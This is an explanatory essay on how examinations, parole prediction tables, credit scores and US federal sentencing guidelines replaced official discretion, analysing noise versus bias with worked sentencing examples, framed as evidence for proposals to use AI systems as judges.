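# Replacing human judgement with rules and scores to reduce bias: the historical record and what it implies for AI judges

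## The complaints about human judgement that four reforms answered

Between the 1880s and the 1980s, fixed procedures partly replaced individual judgement in four kinds of decision about people in the United States. Competitive examinations replaced political appointment to many federal jobs. Statistical tables showed parole boards how prisoners of a given description had fared after release. Credit scores replaced much of the loan officer's in-person assessment of borrowers, and sentencing guidelines set the range of prison terms within which federal judges normally had to stay. Supporters of each change called it a cure for favouritism, arbitrariness or prejudice. People now make the same case for AI systems that would judge disputes or check the work of other AI systems. The older reforms are useful evidence because they ran for decades, long enough for economists, lawyers and historians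 to measure the results.

In this history, automation means replacing an official's judgement with a mechanical rule, whether or not a machine applies it. Theodore Roosevelt, who spent six years on the federal Civil Service Commission before he became president, used "automatic" in this sense in *Applied Idealism*, a chapter of his 1913 autobiography. He wrote that to keep favouritism from deciding who gets a government post, the government must fill it "in some automatic way, which generally means by competitive examination".

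Discretion is an official's freedom to decide a case by their own judgement, as when a customs collector hires whichever applicant he prefers. A mechanical rule is a fixed procedure that gives the same output for the same recorded facts, whoever applies it, as when a clerk adds up the marks and offers the post to the top scorer. Real procedures often mix the two. In 1886, examiners giving the physical examination for bridge keepers in New York City had to say whether the applicant was "apparently a sound man in all respects". *The Representational Consequences of Municipal Civil Service Reform* (Kuipers and Sahn, 2022) cites this question as an opening for bias. Two examiners could easily disagree about the answer, and the wording assumed that the applicant was a man.

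In discrimination law, a protected group is one defined by a trait named in the law, such as race, sex or religion. An American lender, for example, may not refuse an applicant a loan because she is a woman. Poverty is not such a trait, so a procedure can shut out the poor without breaking discrimination law. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when a bank requires a husband's signature from married women but no wife's signature from married men. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disadvantages one protected group more than others. For example, if every applicant for a labouring job must take an English spelling test, more immigrants than natives will fail.

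A proxy is a factor that carries information about a trait the rule does not name. William Lund, Maine's consumer credit regulator, gave an example in the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Perspectives on Credit Scoring and Fair Mortgage Lending*. Industry sources had told him that borrowers lost points for dealing with cheque-cashing firms even when their payment histories matched those of bank customers. Lund suspected that such a factor reflected a person's neighbourhood and way of life more than their chance of repaying.

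### What officials had done with their freedom

Before 1883 federal officials filled posts largely through political and personal connections. Americans called this the spoils system, after the slogan that the spoils belong to the victor. Many appointees had to pay part of their wages to the party machine, as Moreira and Pérez recount in *Who Benefits from Meritocracy?* (2022). Roosevelt remembered a widow with two children who lost her job under this system after working for the government for thirteen or fourteen years. Her bureau chief told her that her work was good but that she had to go because a senator wanted her place for a friend. The chief relented when she said that dismissal meant starvation, but the senator then came in person and threatened the chief's own job. She was dismissed three weeks later. Roosevelt blamed the system that left such choices open to officials more than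 he blamed the senator, and he did not blame the chief.

In July 1881 a disappointed office seeker shot President James Garfield, who died that September. The murder gave reformers the example they needed, and in January 1883 Garfield's successor, Chester Arthur, signed the Pendleton Act, which required examinations for certain federal posts. American Heritage's *Reinventing Government 1882* traces the first examination bill to 1864, well before the murder, and a more carefully debated one to 1867. It also quotes a magazine writer who complained in 1868 that the government had "no test of integrity save that of partisanship". These dates support The Conservative, a Nebraska weekly, which in 1899 disputed a claim by the law's enemies that Congress had passed it "in a burst of hysterics".

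The parole scandal arose from a different kind of discretion, the parole board's power to decide when a prisoner went home. Under the indeterminate sentences of the early twentieth century, the law set only a wide range of years, so in practice the board fixed much of the punishment. In 1926 Illinois prisoners killed a deputy warden during an escape. Police searched his office and found letters showing that he and other prominent officials had been selling parole for cash and political favours. According to *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026), the public had already suspected this and was also alarmed by rising crime. The governor appointed a commission of independent experts. One of them, the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, wrote a table for its report that scored a prisoner's chances of success on parole.

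Lending had no comparable scandal, and the complaint built up more slowly. For much of the twentieth century, loan officers judged an applicant's "character" along with income and collateral, and they could lawfully consider sex and marital status. Lenders discounted wives' earnings and rejected single or divorced women when they would have approved men with the same finances, until Congress banned this in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Complaints about race concerned the help that staff gave applicants as well as the final decision. The Boston Fed series mentions the terms "thick-file syndrome" and "thin-file syndrome", which referred to the allegation that white mortgage applicants got more or better help with their paperwork than minority applicants. If the allegation was true, two families with the same finances could be judged by the same written standard and get different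 answers because an employee had helped one of them build a stronger file.

Two St. Louis bankers, John Robinson and Ken Dunlap, wrote in the same series that when a lender sets aside an established underwriting decision, "the reason is personal more times than not". But their own small bank relied little on scores, and they thought a large down payment could justify ignoring a low score.

Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, wrote in his 1973 book *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order* that the power judges held over prison terms was "terrifying and intolerable" in a society that claimed to live by the rule of law. Time magazine reported that seven years on the bench had appalled him, and that he counted himself among the sentencers whose unbridled power let them be "arbitrary and discriminatory". *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines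 Regime?* (Yang 2013) describes a study of federal judges in and around New York, from a year after Frankel's book, which showed that a defendant whom one judge sent to prison for three years would have received twenty years from another.

Frankel wanted judges to keep considering a defendant's characteristics, but with weights that guidelines would set approximately, "not varying with judicial tastes", as he explained in *This Week's Citation Classic* in 1986. He admitted that nobody yet knew whether this would work, but thought it would at worst improve on what it replaced. A 1983 Senate report had traced unequal punishment to the "unfettered discretion" of both judges and parole authorities. More than fifty years after the Illinois letters, parole boards were again being criticised, this time for inconsistency. The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 had then created a commission to write the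 guidelines.

### How far these were reforms against bias

The reforms were only partly a campaign against prejudice. Bias here means a systematic error in one direction, usually against a group. A senator who takes a widow's job to give it to his friend, or a warden who sells an early release, does a serious wrong that may have nothing to do with the victim's race, sex or religion.

Roosevelt wanted civil service reform to make administration more efficient and, more important to him, to remove public offices from a politics driven by plunder. Democrats had won the House in 1882, and Republicans expected to lose the presidency in 1884. Moreira and Pérez, drawing on earlier historians, report that the Republicans who voted for the Pendleton Act did so because its impartial rules would protect Republican officeholders, whom the party had appointed by favour, from dismissal.

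Examinations also helped when there were too many applicants for a board to interview. As a police commissioner in New York, Roosevelt had to appoint about two thousand officers at one time from six or eight thousand applicants. He valued the examination because a chief cannot know the average applicant. Where a superior had watched a man work for years, Roosevelt preferred the superior's judgement, and he opposed written examinations for promotion. He also fought colleagues who wanted written examinations for carpenters, detectives and the mounted cattle inspectors of the Rio Grande. He proposed testing the inspectors on roping steers and riding bad-tempered horses. By 1915, when he wrote to William Dudley Foulke, another civil service reformer, he doubted that competitive examinations were the best way to find competent officials at all.

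He did explicitly promise impartiality, though. In an 1895 article that Kuipers and Sahn quote, he recommended competitive examinations for local government because they ended "discrimination for or against a man because of his religious convictions". The Chronicles of America quotes him as saying that the New York police commissioners ignored "a man's politics or creed, or where he was born", provided that the man was an American citizen.

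The police examination complicates that promise. One question asked candidates to name five of the New England states. Roosevelt reprinted, for his readers' amusement, the answer of a man "obviously of foreign birth" who listed England, Ireland, Scotland, Wales and Cork. The exam covered only what a good primary school taught, but Roosevelt conceded that some of the men who got such questions wrong would have made good policemen. The exam could count against immigrants even if nobody on the board disliked them, so Roosevelt could truthfully deny disparate treatment even though the test likely had a disparate impact.

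Some historians go further and argue that the reform was meant to shut out immigrants. On this view, which Kuipers and Sahn find in the work of Richard Hofstadter and others, well-educated, native-born Protestants resented the political power of newcomers and expected to beat them at written examinations. On one such account, reformers in Boston believed that Irish labourers voted only to get jobs from ward bosses and would stop voting once the jobs were gone. Roosevelt, a champion of the reform, conceded that it was a movement "from above downwards", led by men who had no wish to be letter-carriers or policemen themselves.

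Kuipers and Sahn separate what reformers intended from who got the jobs afterwards. They do not try to settle the motives of the whole movement, which are hard to prove. This is the right approach to all four cases, because a rule can treat applicants evenly or unevenly whether or not the people who wrote it were prejudiced.

In Illinois the governor wanted what Stevenson and Cox call "damage control", and a frightened public wanted protection from released prisoners. Stevenson and Cox argue that the early tables were also meant to separate prisoners who would reform from those whom the state should hold for as long as the law allowed. They place the tables in the tradition of eugenic criminology, the belief that an inborn inferior class commits most crime. Their evidence about Burgess himself is partly indirect. He belonged to the American Eugenics Society, as many educated people of his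 day might have, but he wrote mostly about neighbourhoods and social conditions and little about heredity. Either way, the table offered impartial treatment to people who could not pay a bribe, but protecting any racial group from prejudice plays no part in Stevenson and Cox's account of why Illinois wanted it.

Lenders adopted credit scoring in large part because it was fast and reduced costs. The Boston Fed series introduces scoring as a source of efficiency and treats fairness to minority borrowers as a concern that scoring had raised. The bankers in the series did see scores and written standards as a check on personal favour, but even a lender with no interest in fairness would have had reason to buy a system that decided thousands of applications quickly.

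Of the four reforms, sentencing reform came closest to being a reform against bias. Yang describes the guidelines as an attempt to reduce differences that came from judges' "preferences and biases" instead of from the offence or the offender. But Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act as part of the Comprehensive Crime Control Act, and reformers wanted punishment to be certain as well as equal. Glick's *Mandatory Sentencing* listed the aims behind mandatory minimums, which are sentences set by statute that a judge may not normally go below: to curb the discretion of judges and parole boards, to equalise sentences, to guarantee some punishment and perhaps to deter crime. A legislator could therefore support such measures for the sake of equality alone or punishment alone.

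Because the reformers had mixed motives, the survival of a procedure is weak evidence that it made decisions fairer. An examination that ended patronage and filled posts quickly gave its sponsors most of what they wanted, regardless of how it affected the chances of the poor or the foreign-born. Finding out whether a procedure made decisions fairer requires comparing outcomes, including those of decisions that the rule does not cover.

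Such a comparison can show three results, and one reform can produce more than one. Bias may fall, as when a Catholic whom a Protestant mayor would have turned away scores well and gets the job. It may also move to a step that the rule leaves open. Roosevelt recounts that when congressmen attacked his commission and cut its money, the commissioners stopped holding examinations in those congressmen's districts and told disappointed applicants that funds were short, until pressure from voters brought the money back. Candidates elsewhere still competed on marks, but the commissioners had used their own discretion to decide who could compete. Or bias may become permanent because it is built into the rule. If an examination rewards schooling that some families cannot get, honest marking repeats the disadvantage every time, and a rejected applicant cannot point to any official who treated him unfairly.

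## Inconsistency and bias as separate faults

Marvin Frankel wrote that unchecked power let judges be both arbitrary and discriminatory. These are different faults. A sentence is arbitrary if it depends on which judge hears the case and discriminatory if it depends on who the defendant is. A reform can eliminate arbitrariness while leaving discrimination unchanged or making it worse.

Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on the same or equivalent cases. If two judges read the same file and one gives three years and the other five, the difference is noise. Bias is the average decision minus the right one. If the right sentence is four years and judges give five on average, the bias is one year. A group gap is the difference in average outcomes between two groups. If men get six years on average and women get five, the gap is one year, whether it comes from prejudice, from differences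 in their crimes or from both.

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, illustrates bias and noise with teams at a shooting range. A team whose rifle has a bent gunsight is biased because its shots all land in the same wrong place, while a team of poor marksmen is noisy because its shots scatter around the bull's-eye. A team can easily have both problems.

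### How the two faults add up

Statisticians often score a set of decisions by its mean squared error. They take each decision's distance from the right answer, square it, and average the squares. Squaring makes large mistakes count heavily, so an error of four years weighs sixteen times as much as an error of one. This total splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Variance is the average squared distance of the decisions from their own average, and here it measures noise. The split works because each decision's error is the sum of two distances: from the decision to the average decision, and from the average decision to the right answer. Squaring that sum gives the two terms above plus a cross term, which averages to zero because distances from an average cancel out. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman, a psychologist who won the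 Nobel prize in economics, described the equation to Nesterak as bias squared plus noise squared. There "noise" means the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

Suppose the right sentence is four years for everyone. Three judges give defendants from group A two, four and six years respectively, and each adds a year for defendants from group B. The table compares these judges with two mechanical rules that might replace them.

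| Who decides | Group | Sentences (years) | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges | A | 2, 4, 6 | 0 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Three judges | B | 3, 5, 7 | 1 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| First rule | A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First rule | B | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second rule | A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second rule | B | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The first rule gives everyone the old average for their group. It removes all the noise, and group B's error falls from 3.67 to 1, but the gap between the groups is still one year. The second rule is just as consistent, but it doubles the gap to two years and raises group B's error to 4, higher than the 3.67 when the three judges disagreed. A real rule could not lawfully use group membership, but a proxy that is common in group B and rare in group A could have much the same effect.

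An auditor who pooled the groups would miss the harm to group B. If the groups are the same size, the second rule cuts the overall error from 3.17 to 2, because group A's error falls by more than group B's rises. A noiseless rule lowers group B's error only if the rule's bias is smaller than about 1.9 years, the square root of the group's original error of 3.67. Any fixed sentence between roughly 2.1 and 5.9 years would meet that condition, so removing noise gives the people who write the rule considerable but limited room for error.

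### Measuring noise

Researchers can measure noise, or how far judges disagree, without knowing what the right sentence is. Kahneman and colleagues compare this to looking at the back of a target, where someone can see how scattered the bullet holes are without seeing the bull's-eye. The simplest method is to give many judges the same file and compare their sentences.

In the spring of 1974, Partridge and Eldridge sent fifty federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont five presentence reports a week for six weeks (*The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, 1974). A presentence report is a probation officer's file on the crime and the defendant. The first twenty reports came from real cases, with the names and dates changed.

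The defendant who could get three years or twenty was in the first of these cases, an extortion and racketeering case. Twelve judges gave him fifteen years or more and twelve gave him eight or less, so the disagreement did not come from one or two eccentric judges. Parole would have narrowed the gap, because the twenty-year prisoner could have sought release after six years and eight months and the three-year prisoner after one year. But parole could not resolve disagreements over prison or probation, and in sixteen of the twenty cases the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all. That disagreement remains in twelve cases even after excluding the five harshest and five mildest sentences in each.

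The judges knew that nobody would serve these sentences, and a few gave unlawful ones, which suggests that they took less care than in court. Partridge and Eldridge therefore looked separately at longer-serving judges and at eight kinds of offence that most judges saw regularly. The spread of sentences was very similar, and they concluded that the experiment was a reasonably good guide to real courtrooms. In *The Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, however, Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999) accept such exercises as powerful evidence that judges differ, but not as a good estimate of how much they differ in practice.

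Partridge and Eldridge ranked all fifty judges by severity in thirteen cases and found only two who were consistently harsh and one who was consistently lenient, so a few "hanging judges" do not account for the spread. One judge whose average was close to the middle gave the mildest sentence in one case and the second harshest in another.

Arnold Kling, an economist who reviewed *Noise* for Econlib, uses baseball umpires to explain the book's terms for these differences. Level noise arises when some umpires call more strikes than others. Pattern noise arises when one umpire calls a close fastball a strike and a close curveball a ball, while another does the reverse. Occasion noise arises when the same umpire calls the same pitch differently on different days. The 1974 experiment could not separate occasion noise from pattern noise, because no judge sentenced the same file twice.

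Many federal courthouses assign cases to judges at random so that lawyers cannot shop for a sympathetic one. No two defendants are identical, but over many cases each judge receives about the same mix of serious and minor crimes and of long and short criminal records. If one judge's average sentence differs from a colleague's by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the judges. Hofer and colleagues compare this to a drug trial in which the judges are the treatments.

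The method works only if cases are assigned to judges at random. Hofer and colleagues left out senior judges, who may choose some of their cases, and courthouses where they could not confirm random assignment, which left forty-one cities. Yang applied the same logic to records of more than 600,000 defendants from 2000 to 2009.

Comparing averages misses most pattern noise. If one judge gives two years for fraud and six for drug dealing, and another does the opposite, both average four years when they hear equal numbers of each, and they appear to agree. Hofer and colleagues therefore call differences in averages the "tip of the iceberg". They cite an analysis of sentences imposed in northern California before the guidelines, in which the judges' general severity explained 2.3 per cent of the variation and their different reactions to particular kinds of case explained another 9 per cent.

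### Why bias is harder to measure

Random assignment reveals differences between judges, so it does not reveal a prejudice they all share equally. In the worked example, if each of the three judges hears equal numbers from both groups, their average sentences are 2.5, 4.5 and 6.5 years. If none of them penalised group B, the averages would be 2, 4 and 6. The averages are two years apart either way, so a researcher who compared the judges would report the same inter-judge disparity. The researcher could catch a judge who was more prejudiced than the others, because that judge's gap between the groups would be unusually large.

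Judges may well share a bias in practice. Hofer and colleagues cite the criminologist Cassia Spohn, who reported that Black and white judges alike sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white ones. Comparing the two sets of judges could not have revealed this, so Spohn had to compare defendants. Defendants are assigned to judges by chance, but Black and white defendants may differ in their crimes and criminal records, so a gap in sentences between the two groups does not by itself prove bias.

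To show that a gap between two groups' sentences is bias, one needs a benchmark for what each defendant should have received, and people usually dispute that benchmark. Hofer and colleagues give the example of an offender who is raising young children. Many people think a judge should try to keep such a parent out of prison, but this can look unfair to a childless offender who committed the same crime. If women more often care for children, part of the gap between men's and women's sentences is justified on the first view and is bias on the second. Even researchers who agree on the purposes of punishment can disagree about which differences between defendants to adjust for.

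An experiment can avoid part of this dispute. Partridge and Eldridge prepared ten further files in two versions that differed in one respect, such as whether the defendant had pleaded guilty, and gave each version to a random half of the judges. They did not test race. If a researcher varied only the defendant's race, anyone who thinks race should be irrelevant could check whether both versions got the same average sentence, without having to know the right sentence. Such a test could detect disparate treatment even if every judge practised it. It would not settle how much weight a judge or a rule should give to a fact, such as a prior arrest, that is more common in one group than the other.

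### Whether reducing noise is worth having in itself

Kahneman and colleagues argue that organisations should reduce noise for its own sake, partly because this improves accuracy. For any given amount of bias, less variance means less total error. Mistakes in opposite directions do not cancel out, because sentencing one prisoner to two years too few does not make up for sentencing another to two years too many.

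Their other argument is about fairness. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book, describes a study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years. It is unfair for a defendant's sentence to depend this much on which judge hears the case, even if the judges are right on average. Organisations also tend to be unaware of the problem. Executives in one survey expected experts to differ by about 10 per cent, but when insurance underwriters assessed the same cases, the median difference was 55 per cent.

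Kahneman recommended a rule or an algorithm for simple judgements, such as the Apgar score that doctors use to assess newborn babies. He wanted judges to assess the parts of a case separately and factually before forming an overall view, and did not think a simple rule would be enough for them. *(De)Noise* (2024) gives more support to using algorithms. It reports an experiment on several ways of making people's decisions more consistent, in which all the treatments that significantly improved accuracy and consistency relied on an algorithm.

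The argument from accuracy is weaker for sentencing than for insurance. Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021), a critical review of the book, quotes a concession in the book that the error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", where it is hard to say what the true value is. An insurer eventually learns what a policy cost, but no later event reveals how many years a robber deserved. The four years in the worked example are therefore an assumption. The equation also treats a year too many and a year too few as equally bad, and many people would not. The argument from fairness still holds despite these objections, and Prospect's reviewer agrees that widely varying sentences are unfair.

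A consistent system may still apply a bad policy to everyone. In *Policy Discretion and Congress's Sentencing Acid Trip*, Osler (2008) argued that without a clear goal, uniform sentencing is "as likely to be uniformly wrong as it is to be uniformly right". Visible disagreement can help people notice a bad policy. When one judge gives probation and another gives prison for the same conduct, lawyers and legislators can compare the results and have a reason to demand an explanation. Frankel, who chaired the subcommittee that organised the 1974 study, hoped in his foreword that its picture of the judges would encourage proposals for law reform.

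One example in *Noise* supports this objection. Some child protection managers send far more children to foster care than others. Years later, the children these managers sent away had higher rates of delinquency and teenage parenthood, and they earned less. Kahneman and colleagues present this as harm done by noise, but researchers could measure the harm because other managers had chosen differently. If every manager had followed the same strict rule, at least as many children would have suffered, and researchers would have had no such comparison to reveal it.

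Learning this way still harmed those children. An agency could instead introduce a rule in only some places and compare the results. Hofer and colleagues thought that trying the sentencing guidelines in a random half of the states would have been the ideal experiment, but unethical.

A fixed rule can also make bias easier to find. In the worked example, the extra year for group B is hard to spot when sentences range from two to seven years, but obvious when every A gets four years and every B gets five. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, warns that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination when their inputs, or the outcomes they predict, reflect it, but he thinks properly built ones could do a great deal to reduce it. Reducing it would require someone to compare the groups and have the power to change the rule. In 2007, twenty years after the federal sentencing guidelines took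 effect, the Supreme Court allowed federal judges to depart from a guideline because they thought it was bad policy.

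## Sentencing guidelines: consistent sentences and unequal ones

From November 1987 until January 2005, federal sentencing guidelines required judges to calculate a range of months for each defendant and, with few exceptions, choose a sentence within it. Judges must still calculate the range, but they may now choose a sentence outside it. The same courts have therefore sentenced people without guidelines, under binding guidelines and under advisory ones. Researchers' comparisons of these periods provide a fairly direct test of whether a rule that makes judges agree also makes sentences more equal between groups.

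### How a judge calculates the range

Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), the judge starts with the offence of conviction, which depends on what the prosecutor charged. The judge looks up its base offence level, a number that represents how serious that type of crime is. Specific offence characteristics then raise or lower the number. In drug cases, for example, the judge adds two levels if the defendant kept a building for making or selling drugs. Further adjustments cover the victim, the defendant's role, obstruction of justice and acceptance of responsibility, which usually means pleading guilty. The final offence level ranges from 1 to 43.

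The judge also adds up points for the defendant's earlier sentences, and the total puts the defendant in one of six criminal history categories. The offence level determines the row of a table, and the history category determines the column. The table has 258 boxes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process*, and each box gives a range in months. Except in boxes that end in life imprisonment, the ranges are narrow, with the top exceeding the bottom by about 25% or six months, whichever is greater.

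Suppose an importer falsifies invoices and avoids $300,000 in customs duty. He directs one employee who helps him, he pleads guilty early, and he once received a two-year prison sentence for another crime. His base level comes from a table of tax losses, which the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) revised from 1 November 2026, and his sentencing range comes from the Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025). If no other adjustment applies, the calculation runs as follows.

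| Step | Fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base offence level | $300,000 in unpaid duty | 16 |
| Role in the offence | He directed an employee | +2 |
| Acceptance of responsibility | He pleaded guilty early | −3 |
| Final offence level | | 15 |
| Criminal history | One earlier prison sentence, 3 points | Category II |
| Guideline range | Level 15, Category II | 21–27 months |

The arithmetic is mechanical, but the judge must first decide how much duty the importer avoided and whether he directed the employee or merely worked beside him. Without the role adjustment, his range would be 15–21 months. With it, the range rises in steps as the duty increases. It would be the same at $350,000 as at $300,000, but at $350,001 it would rise to 27–33 months.

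While the guidelines were binding, a judge could "depart" from the range only for one of a limited set of reasons, which the judge had to state on the record and an appeal court could review. *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History* (2025) recounts that the Supreme Court loosened this control in 1996 by telling appeal courts to defer to trial judges' departures. The rate of downward departures, excluding those given for helping prosecutors, then doubled from a low base. Congress responded in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which made such departures harder to get and easier for the government to appeal.

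A judge today can impose a sentence outside the range, called a variance, after considering a wider set of factors that Congress listed, including the defendant's history, the purposes of punishment and the need to avoid unwarranted disparities. The appeal court opinion *United States v. Moon Seals* (Tymkovich, 2026) describes a man who had threatened members of Congress. His offence level of 20 and Category I placement gave a range of 33–41 months. The government, the probation office and the defendant all asked for probation instead, and the judge agreed "with severe hesitation". Within days the man threatened a former federal official, and the court revoked his probation.

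### How much judges differed before, during and after binding guidelines

Anderson, Kling and Stith, whose 1999 results Yang summarises, compared judges in twenty-five cities where case assignment was sufficiently random. The expected difference in sentence length between judges was 17 per cent, or 4.9 months, in 1986 and 1987, and 11 per cent, or 3.9 months, from 1988 to 1993. The difference fell by about a third in percentage terms but only a fifth in months, because sentences were getting longer. If the percentages are shares of the average sentence, that average rose from about 29 months to about 35. The smaller improvement, in months, arguably matters more to defendants because it reflects the time they serve.

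Hofer and colleagues found that the share of variation in sentences that came from the judge's overall severity fell from 2.32 per cent in 1984–85 to 1.24 per cent in 1994–95. Both shares are small because most of the variation comes from differences between crimes and between criminal records. In some analyses by the Commission, factors that the law tells judges to weigh explained as much as 70 per cent of the variation in prison terms. Hofer and colleagues called the guidelines a "modest but meaningful success", but the improvement was uneven. Some types of case showed none, others improved only in some cities, and some differences between regions grew, particularly in drug trafficking cases.

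Two of these three researchers worked for the Sentencing Commission, so a reader might suspect them of favouring its guidelines. But Kate Stith, a prominent critic of binding guidelines, co-wrote the other study, and it found a change in the same direction. This makes the suspicion less troubling.

A better objection is that, before the sentencing guidelines, a judge ordinarily set only the maximum time a prisoner could be held, and the United States Parole Commission chose the release date using its own guidelines. Alschuler (2005), in *Disparity*, therefore argued that researchers should compare time served. The Sentencing Commission had tried this in a 1991 evaluation and, in most of the groups it compared, found no statistically significant reduction in the variation of expected time served. Hofer and colleagues also accept that the parole guidelines had already reduced differences in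 time served.

Some of the credit given to the sentencing guidelines therefore belongs to another written rule, which hardly shows that rules fail to make punishment more consistent. Parole also could not settle judges' disagreements over whether to impose prison or probation, which the 1974 experiment revealed. The Sentencing Commission dealt with these mainly by requiring prison for most offenders.

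In January 2005, in *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court held that binding guidelines violated the right to trial by jury. Judges had been raising the required range based on facts that no jury had found, such as the amount of money or drugs involved. To remedy this, the Court struck out the provisions that made the guidelines binding. Two decisions in 2007 gave judges more discretion. *Gall* stopped appeal courts from presuming that a sentence outside the range was unreasonable, and *Kimbrough* let judges reject a guideline because they disagreed with its policy.

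Differences between judges then grew. Yang compared the average judge in a courthouse with one who was harsher by one standard deviation, which means harsher than about five colleagues in six if severity follows a bell curve. Before *Booker*, drawing the harsher judge added 2.6 months to a defendant's sentence. After *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, it added 5.3 months. *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang 2014), the published version of the study, covered almost 400,000 defendants and also found that the difference doubled. Judges appointed after *Booker* appeared less attached to the guidelines than those who had worked under the binding version.

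Judges reacted very differently to the same freedom, which an average of this kind does not show. Yang cites a study by Ryan Scott of ten judges in the Boston courthouse. Some kept giving below-range sentences at their old rate of around 16 per cent, while others' rates went as high as 53 per cent. Where no mandatory minimum applied, the gap in sentence length between the lenient and the harsh judges was more than two years.

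The later rise in disparity strengthens the earlier findings. Disparity could have fallen after 1987 for many reasons, since Congress abolished parole and rewrote the drug laws at about the same time. But a fall when the guidelines became binding, followed by a rise when they stopped being binding, is harder to explain any other way. The guidelines probably made judges modestly more consistent.

### The gap between Black and white defendants

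Congress told the Commission to make the guidelines "entirely neutral" as to race, sex, national origin, creed and socioeconomic status. Congress also said it was generally inappropriate to base prison terms on education, employment or family ties, which can favour better-off defendants. The guideline calculation therefore does not include race.

Nevertheless, Hofer and colleagues report that the gap in average sentences between white defendants and Black and Hispanic defendants grew after the guidelines came in. They call this surprising. Their explanation has to involve the kinds of crimes and criminal records that came before the courts, or how the rules weighed them, because studies from both before and after the guidelines found little or no effect of race once they adjusted for the legally relevant factors. There was thus little sign that judges had begun to treat otherwise identical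 defendants worse because they were Black.

Such studies cannot show whether the legally relevant factors deserve their weight, and the weight given to whether cocaine was crack or powder was extreme. Crack is powder cocaine cooked into a smokable form. Under a 1986 statute, a dealer faced a mandatory minimum of five years for 5 grams of crack or 500 grams of powder, a ratio of 100 to 1. The Commission built the same ratio into its drug table. Most people sentenced for crack in federal courts were Black.

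An invented example shows how such a rule can widen a group gap when every judge applies it faithfully. Suppose that a court sentences 100 defendants from group A and 100 from group B for selling the same weight of cocaine. Twenty of the As and eighty of the Bs sold crack, and the others sold powder. At first the judges disagree with one another but treat the two drugs alike, and both groups average five years. A new rule then requires six years for crack and four for powder. The averages become:

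group A: (20 × 6 + 80 × 4) ÷ 100 = 4.4 years

group B: (80 × 6 + 20 × 4) ÷ 100 = 5.6 years

The judges no longer disagree, but the two groups' average sentences, which used to be equal, now differ by more than a year. A researcher who adjusted for the type of drug would find no effect of group membership, since As and Bs who sold crack all received six years. In discrimination law, this is disparate impact without disparate treatment.

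Whether the new gap is also bias depends on whether selling crack deserves the extra years. The Commission changed its mind about this. In 1995 it reported gross unwarranted disparities in the punishment of cocaine offences and voted to lower the penalties for crack. Congress quickly passed a law to overturn the vote, as *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History* recounts, and President Clinton signed it. The body that Congress had created to set sentences had thus concluded that judges were consistently imposing sentences for crack that were too long.

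Congress and the Commission shared responsibility for that mistake. Congress chose the ratio and wrote it into the mandatory minimums. The Commission extended it to the guideline ranges, including those for quantities too small to trigger any minimum. After 1995 Congress was responsible for both the minimums and the ranges, because it had stopped the Commission from correcting its table. *Booker* later made the guidelines advisory but left the mandatory minimums binding, so a judge who thought the ratio unjust could go below the guideline range but not below the statutory minimum. The Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 cut the ratio to about 18 to 1 and raised the threshold for the ten-year minimum to 280 grams of crack.

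Baron-Evans and Stith (2012), in *Booker Rules*, attribute much of the remaining racial disparity to mandatory minimums, which apply most often to Black defendants. They also argue that judges used their new freedom to offset disparity built into the guidelines. The Commission's studies of race after *Booker* suggested the opposite, and Baron-Evans worked for federal public defenders. The argument about the minimums does not depend on that dispute, because a statute that forbids a judge to go below ten years will raise the average sentence of whichever group it covers most, even if the judge is impartial.

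The cocaine ratio does not explain all of the change in the average gap. Criminal records, the mix of offences the government prosecuted and the general rise in drug sentences could all have contributed. But the ratio could widen the gap without any judge becoming more prejudiced.

### Alschuler's objection that unlike cases received like sentences

Alschuler doubted that the guidelines had produced equality even among people of the same race. He imagined a lottery in which everyone who draws the same number gets the same punishment. This would be unfair despite its consistency, because a ticket number is not a good reason for punishing someone. Equality, he argued, requires consistently applying a principle that makes moral sense. More uniform sentences for the same offence level therefore do not establish greater equality, since the offence level may itself be a poor measure of guilt.

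His best example is LSD, which dealers sell in tiny doses soaked into paper or sugar. The guidelines and the mandatory minimums based the sentence on the weight of the "mixture or substance" containing the drug, and sugar cubes weigh more than blotter paper. A dealer who sold 100 grams of LSD in sugar cubes received a sentence three times as severe as one who sold the same amount in blotter paper, and nineteen times as severe as one who sold it pure. The appeal judge Richard Posner wrote that punishing by the weight of the carrier made as much sense as punishing by the weight of the defendant. The Supreme Court upheld the method in 1991.

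Some comparisons between crimes looked equally odd. Alschuler quotes Osler, who found that a woman with six grams of crack for her own use had a higher offence level than a man who killed a baby by recklessly shaking it. Trial judges sometimes departed from the guidelines to even out the sentences of people who had committed a crime together, but appeal courts nearly always reversed these decisions for the sake of uniformity with cases elsewhere.

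The Commission also had to decide how severe the uniform sentence should be. It said it had based most guidelines on past practice, but Alschuler points out that its averages left out the more than 40 per cent of federal offenders who had not gone to prison. The Commission reduced the averages to allow for this, by what he calls guesswork, and federal sentences rose substantially as a result. Someone who would have been assigned a lenient judge in 1985 might therefore have been worse off under the guidelines, even if sentences no longer depended on the judge at all.

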